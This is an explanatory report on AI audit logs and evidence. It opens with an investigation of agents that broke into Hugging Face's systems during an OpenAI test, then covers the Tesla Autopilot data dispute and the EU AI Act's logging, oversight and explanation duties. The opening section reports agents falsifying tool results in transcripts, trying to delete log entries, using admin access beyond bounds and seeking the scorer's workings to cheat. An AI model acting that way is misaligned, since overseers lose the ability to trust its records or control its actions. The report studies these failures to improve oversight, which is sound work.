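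Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh copy of the package service that day had erased the earlier message board. OpenAI also reported that it had preserved the old service's storage, and its report lists events going back to April. It evidently had some earlier records, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine them.

Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to the systems that held it. The investigators found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and they consider serious alteration unlikely. However, they had no transcripts from the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. If someone outside OpenAI had held a checkpoint of the board from 13 July, they could have established whether the entries made before then had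 changed.

Other entries were false from the start, because agents had deliberately falsified tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the transcript shows an immediate result of "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would have preserved this false result like any other entry. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but their first search for deception had missed all of them, and they acknowledge that skilful falsification would be harder to spot.

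The agents falsified results because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had solved the task, although OpenAI ran no such check. Their tampering is an argument for keeping at least one record that the agent cannot access.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, but the investigators found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Perhaps the monitors receive a different record, or OpenAI meant only attempts to change earlier entries. A buyer who is given a similar assurance should ask which log it covers.

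### Judging motive from the records

No human could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which contained errors. It omitted a large amount of data from one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no specific sign of this.

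These limits matter most in explaining why the agents attacked. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information about how the scorer worked. Part of the evidence came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

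| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so these counts hardly separate them. The model also labeled each agent with a main reason, which was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not check the labels in detail and believe the two motives were often ambiguous. For example, an agent might want another agent's transcript to see how the scorer had treated it.

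The sequence of events supports their view more strongly. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task. They didn't use this method because they thought the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. Many also believed their own task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been less useful to them than information about the scorer. OpenAI nevertheless describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

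The records show that the agents were trying to cheat the test and often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face's systems were out of bounds. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Reasoning traces can omit causes, so the absence of a motive from a trace is weak evidence that the agent didn't have it. When an agent states that an action is out of bounds and then takes it, that is much stronger evidence that it knew it was crossing a limit.

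Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The finding that the agents were trying to cheat is well established. The more likely of two overlapping explanations is that they did so mainly to learn about the scorer.

### Who controls the evidence

OpenAI let the investigators read raw reasoning that its customers never receive. It also set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had requested. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited quotations of reasoning to thirty passages, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators'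 private version.

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report says so. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), who summarizes the joint report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

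It is a good precedent for access but a weaker one for independence, because OpenAI could have declined to invite anyone. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess the planned remedies. That could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the developer's systems.

A vendor may be less willing to give records to people who are suing it. In 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company partly responsible and awarded about $243 million against it.

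According to The Washington Post, Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash. A hacker working with the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent a file about the collision to Tesla's servers shortly afterwards. Tesla then found the data on its servers. A lawyer for the company called its handling of the data clumsy but denied any impropriety.

The recovered data helped the plaintiffs show what the car had recorded before the collision. This evidence may not have decided the case, since the jury also heard about Autopilot's design and how Tesla had promoted it. The late discovery does not prove that anyone hid the file on purpose. But without the data on the car's computer, which was outside Tesla's control, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to challenge Tesla's statement. A signed receipt for the upload, like the ones Beshane's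 system issues, would have made the dispute easier to settle if somebody other than Tesla had kept it.

When an applicant appeals, the benefits office, like Tesla, holds the log and has an interest in the outcome. If the office chooses which entries to send, the appeal panel should ask how it chose them. The panel could also request every entry for that application and compare them with a record from another source, such as the tax register's own list of searches.

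### Incidents without a report

These cases are a poor sample for judging how often logs work, because each left enough evidence to reconstruct at least part of what happened, and somebody investigated it. Suppose 100 incidents occur and 70 leave a usable record. If somebody investigates 20 of those 70, and ten investigations lead to a public report, all ten reports will describe a usable record, even though 30 of the 100 incidents left none.

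The Hugging Face attack was also unusually easy to notice. Earlier activity by agents had crashed an internal service at OpenAI, and the victim was a technology company with its own monitoring. An agent that quietly read a few files from a smaller organisation might not have triggered an alert at either the AI developer or the victim. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent incidents that were large or disruptive, or that affected someone able to detect them.

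Searching old logs can uncover some incidents that nobody reported, as OpenAI's review of past runs did for communication between agents. But investigators find only the behaviour they search for, and only in the records that survive. The benefits office could also take a random sample of closed applications, including ones that never led to a complaint, and try to reconstruct each decision from its log. The share it could not reconstruct would be a direct estimate of how often its logs are inadequate for an investigation.

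## What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act will make some of the checks described so far compulsory for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and others to the deployer, which uses it. The definition of a provider explicitly includes public authorities in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A benefits office that builds its own screen around a bought-in model may therefore be both provider and deployer.

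### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 12 to 15, 19, 26 and 86 unchanged.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
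| Public authorities' systems already in service when the duties begin | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

If the benefits office starts using its system in November 2027, it could have until August 2030 to comply. A significant change to the design would make the duties apply sooner, and replacing the language model might count as one. For products such as mammography software, the Commission may limit some duties, including those on logs and oversight, if other EU laws already give equal protection.

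The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act was not postponed with other parts of the Act, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on the right before then.

### Who must show what to whom

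| Article | Who has the duty | What they must provide | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | Those who monitor the system |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions, including accuracy figures | Deployer |
| 14 | Provider | A system that people can oversee | Deployer's reviewers |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Logs kept for at least six months | Authorities that ask for them, among others |
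| 86 | Deployer | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | Person affected |

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the log: identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. A log kept for these purposes could also help someone check an individual refusal, though that is not a listed purpose. aai-institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for developers, notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. The one exception is that a system for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must at least log when each use began and ended, the database it searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. This list does not apply to a benefits system, which could probably comply without recording what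 the caseworker's screen showed.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or checkpoints. It also doesn't require an independent record, and without one even a perfect hash chain can't prove that a log is complete. Article 15 requires cybersecurity measures, but these concern attempts by unauthorised outsiders to interfere with a system, so they don't cover an office that rewrites its own log.

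Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Logs kept for only six months would still be available for an appeal after four months, but not for a court case that starts after eight. If the developer of a bought-in model is neither the provider nor the deployer of the benefits system, these articles would not require it to keep its own copies of the model's replies. Dai and colleagues used such copies to check their independent record.

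Authorities may be able to get more. If one company developed both the model and the system, that company generally answers to the European Commission's AI Office, which has the power under EU law to demand access to the system, explanations of how it works, and the retention of relevant data. If the benefits office bought its system from a separate software firm, a national authority would supervise that firm instead.

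### Accuracy, awareness and explanations

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (RGPD, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*). The instructions must include the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the Act does not name a measure of calibration or discrimination. A provider could therefore report the same 90% accuracy with either Scorer A or Scorer B, the invented scorers compared earlier, although only B's scores helped find the errors.

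The instructions must also cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. The Act doesn't require testing whether an explanation is faithful, for example by planting a known cause and checking that the explanation mentions it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias. But a caseworker who knows about automation bias can still sign a wrong refusal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce.

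Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The 2026 amendment also relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An inspector could examine training records for all of this without learning how many errors the caseworkers catch. The Act could be read more strictly, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and an authority could ask for evidence of that. The Act does not specify what evidence is needed.

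Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles the applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The office might write that the system recommended refusal, a caseworker reviewed the file, and her savings exceeded the limit. All three statements could be true even if her surname had influenced the recommendation. The explanation helps her challenge the stated grounds, but it may not reveal an influence that the office hasn't detected.

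### Evidence held by the model's developer

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist, developed with a bank, for recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The firm that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance but depends on the model's developer for much of the technical evidence. Punzi and colleagues argue that gaps in this information make oversight harder for the employer and ultimately affect the job applicant. They have not yet evaluated the checklist quantitatively.

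Article 25 offers a partial remedy by requiring the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A provider could use the agreement to ask for token probabilities, notice of model changes, or copies of the model's replies. But Article 25 doesn't list any of these, so a large developer could argue that they are unnecessary.

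### Standards that few people can read

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was a final draft in September 2026. It would bring the legal presumption of conformity only if European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission listed it. The European draft prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was under approval that month.

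Standards bodies usually sell the full text of a standard and publish only a preview with the title, scope, definitions and table of contents. A preview can show that a standard covers logging and how it defines an event, but not whether a provider must use a hash chain, place a checkpoint with an outside party or record what the reviewer saw, because those details would be in the requirements. If a vendor claims that its log follows ISO/IEC 24970, the benefits office should ask which edition or draft the vendor used and how the standard protects entries from the operator. The office would need the full text to check the answers.

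### Drafts from the IETF and NIST

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is more explicit about tampering. The draft covers how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act, and Zhao and colleagues quote its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The rule applies only to software that claims to implement the draft, which is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

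The draft lists seven fields that every audit record must contain. They include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the benefits system sent a refusal letter, without recording the address. In its 2026 list of risks for agents, the security organisation OWASP asks developers to log such details.

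The IETF draft is stricter about approvals. It introduces the distinction between a click on "confirm" and a separately issued permission, which decided the case of the email to the press address. The draft leaves each organisation to write the policy its agents must follow and the criteria for judging whether they did.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also had two relevant drafts open in September 2026. The first, on documentation, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later. The benefits office's review threshold of 0.80 and its rule that a caseworker signs every refusal are part of the system, so documentation that followed the draft could omit both. The second, on evaluation, warns that benchmarks often measure stand-ins for the quality people care about. In comments to NIST, Zhao proposed that evaluation records specify exactly what was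 tested and that model documentation include the versions of an agent's tools.

Zhao and colleagues find that all the drafts they could read describe what a system should record or make possible, but do not specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim, such as that a caseworker reviewed every refusal.

### Thirty-seven documents from the UK and the EU

Yorke looked for similar gaps in 19 UK and 18 EU documents that set expectations for AI in public services, including the AI Act, its 2026 amendment, government guidance and audit guides. She sorted their passages by who decides, who tests, who cooperates and who is accountable for the result. Under both sets, organisations should test AI before use, monitor it, retest it after changes and have people review its outputs where the stakes are high, but the documents leave many of the details open.

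| Choice | UK documents | EU documents |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and pass mark | Public bodies choose | Provider chooses, before testing |
| Stability over repeated runs | Guidance recommends repeating prompts | Consistent performance required, but no statistic named |
| Outputs that a person reviews | Depends on use and uncertainty | Depends on risk and context |
| Information about a bought-in model | Public record may leave the model's specification blank | Instructions must state accuracy |
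| Response to a failed check | Seldom specified | Deployer must suspend use if it has reason to suspect certain risks |

In one UK testing framework's example, a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A system that got 150 of 1,000 benefit decisions wrong could therefore pass. The framework also recommends testing whether people without technical training can spot invented facts, bias and irrelevant answers. This comes closer than anything in Article 14 to measuring how many errors reviewers catch, but the framework is non-binding guidance.

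The table compares mostly non-binding UK guidance with a set of EU documents that includes a binding law, so it does not show which legal system is stricter overall. Yorke analysed the documents' contents and did not study whether public bodies comply with them. She used AI tools to help with the coding and checked every entry herself, but she reports no measure of agreement with a second coder. She cautions that broader duties in the documents may already cover some of the checks they do not name.

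### Who should choose the measure

There is a good case for letting organisations choose how to test their systems. Yorke draws on research into management-based regulation, in which the law requires organisations to develop controls but lets them decide the details because they know the task best. In this view, the lack of a numerical threshold in the law is not in itself a failure. The sepsis alerts support this argument, since any single legal threshold would have been wrong for most of the four health systems.

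But an organisation that can choose its measure can choose a flattering one. In the earlier invented sample of 1,000 proposed grants, 60 were wrong, and a threshold of 0.80 sent half of those errors to a caseworker. The vendor could truthfully report that 94% of the recommendations were right, or that 96.6% of the grants issued without review were right. It could also report that half the errors went out unchecked, but no vendor would advertise that. Leaving out difficult cases also makes results look better. In Yorke's experiment, keeping only the questions on which all eight setups agreed raised reported accuracy by about nine percentage points.

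The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. This makes it harder to pick the best-looking figure afterwards, but a provider can still choose an easy measure at the start or try several informally before the official test. For most uses in Annex III, including public benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to approve the choice of measures before the system goes into use.

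Yorke would still let organisations choose but would require them to justify their choices. They would have to report how much the answers vary between runs and setups, which cases they left out of the test, and how they calculate any score that sends cases to a reviewer. A law could go further and specify a few figures that every organisation must report, while letting each decide what level is acceptable. For a benefits system, these might be the error rate among decisions issued without review and the share of deliberately inserted errors that caseworkers catch. Such figures would be harder to produce for tasks without clear right answers, like summarising a forty-page file.
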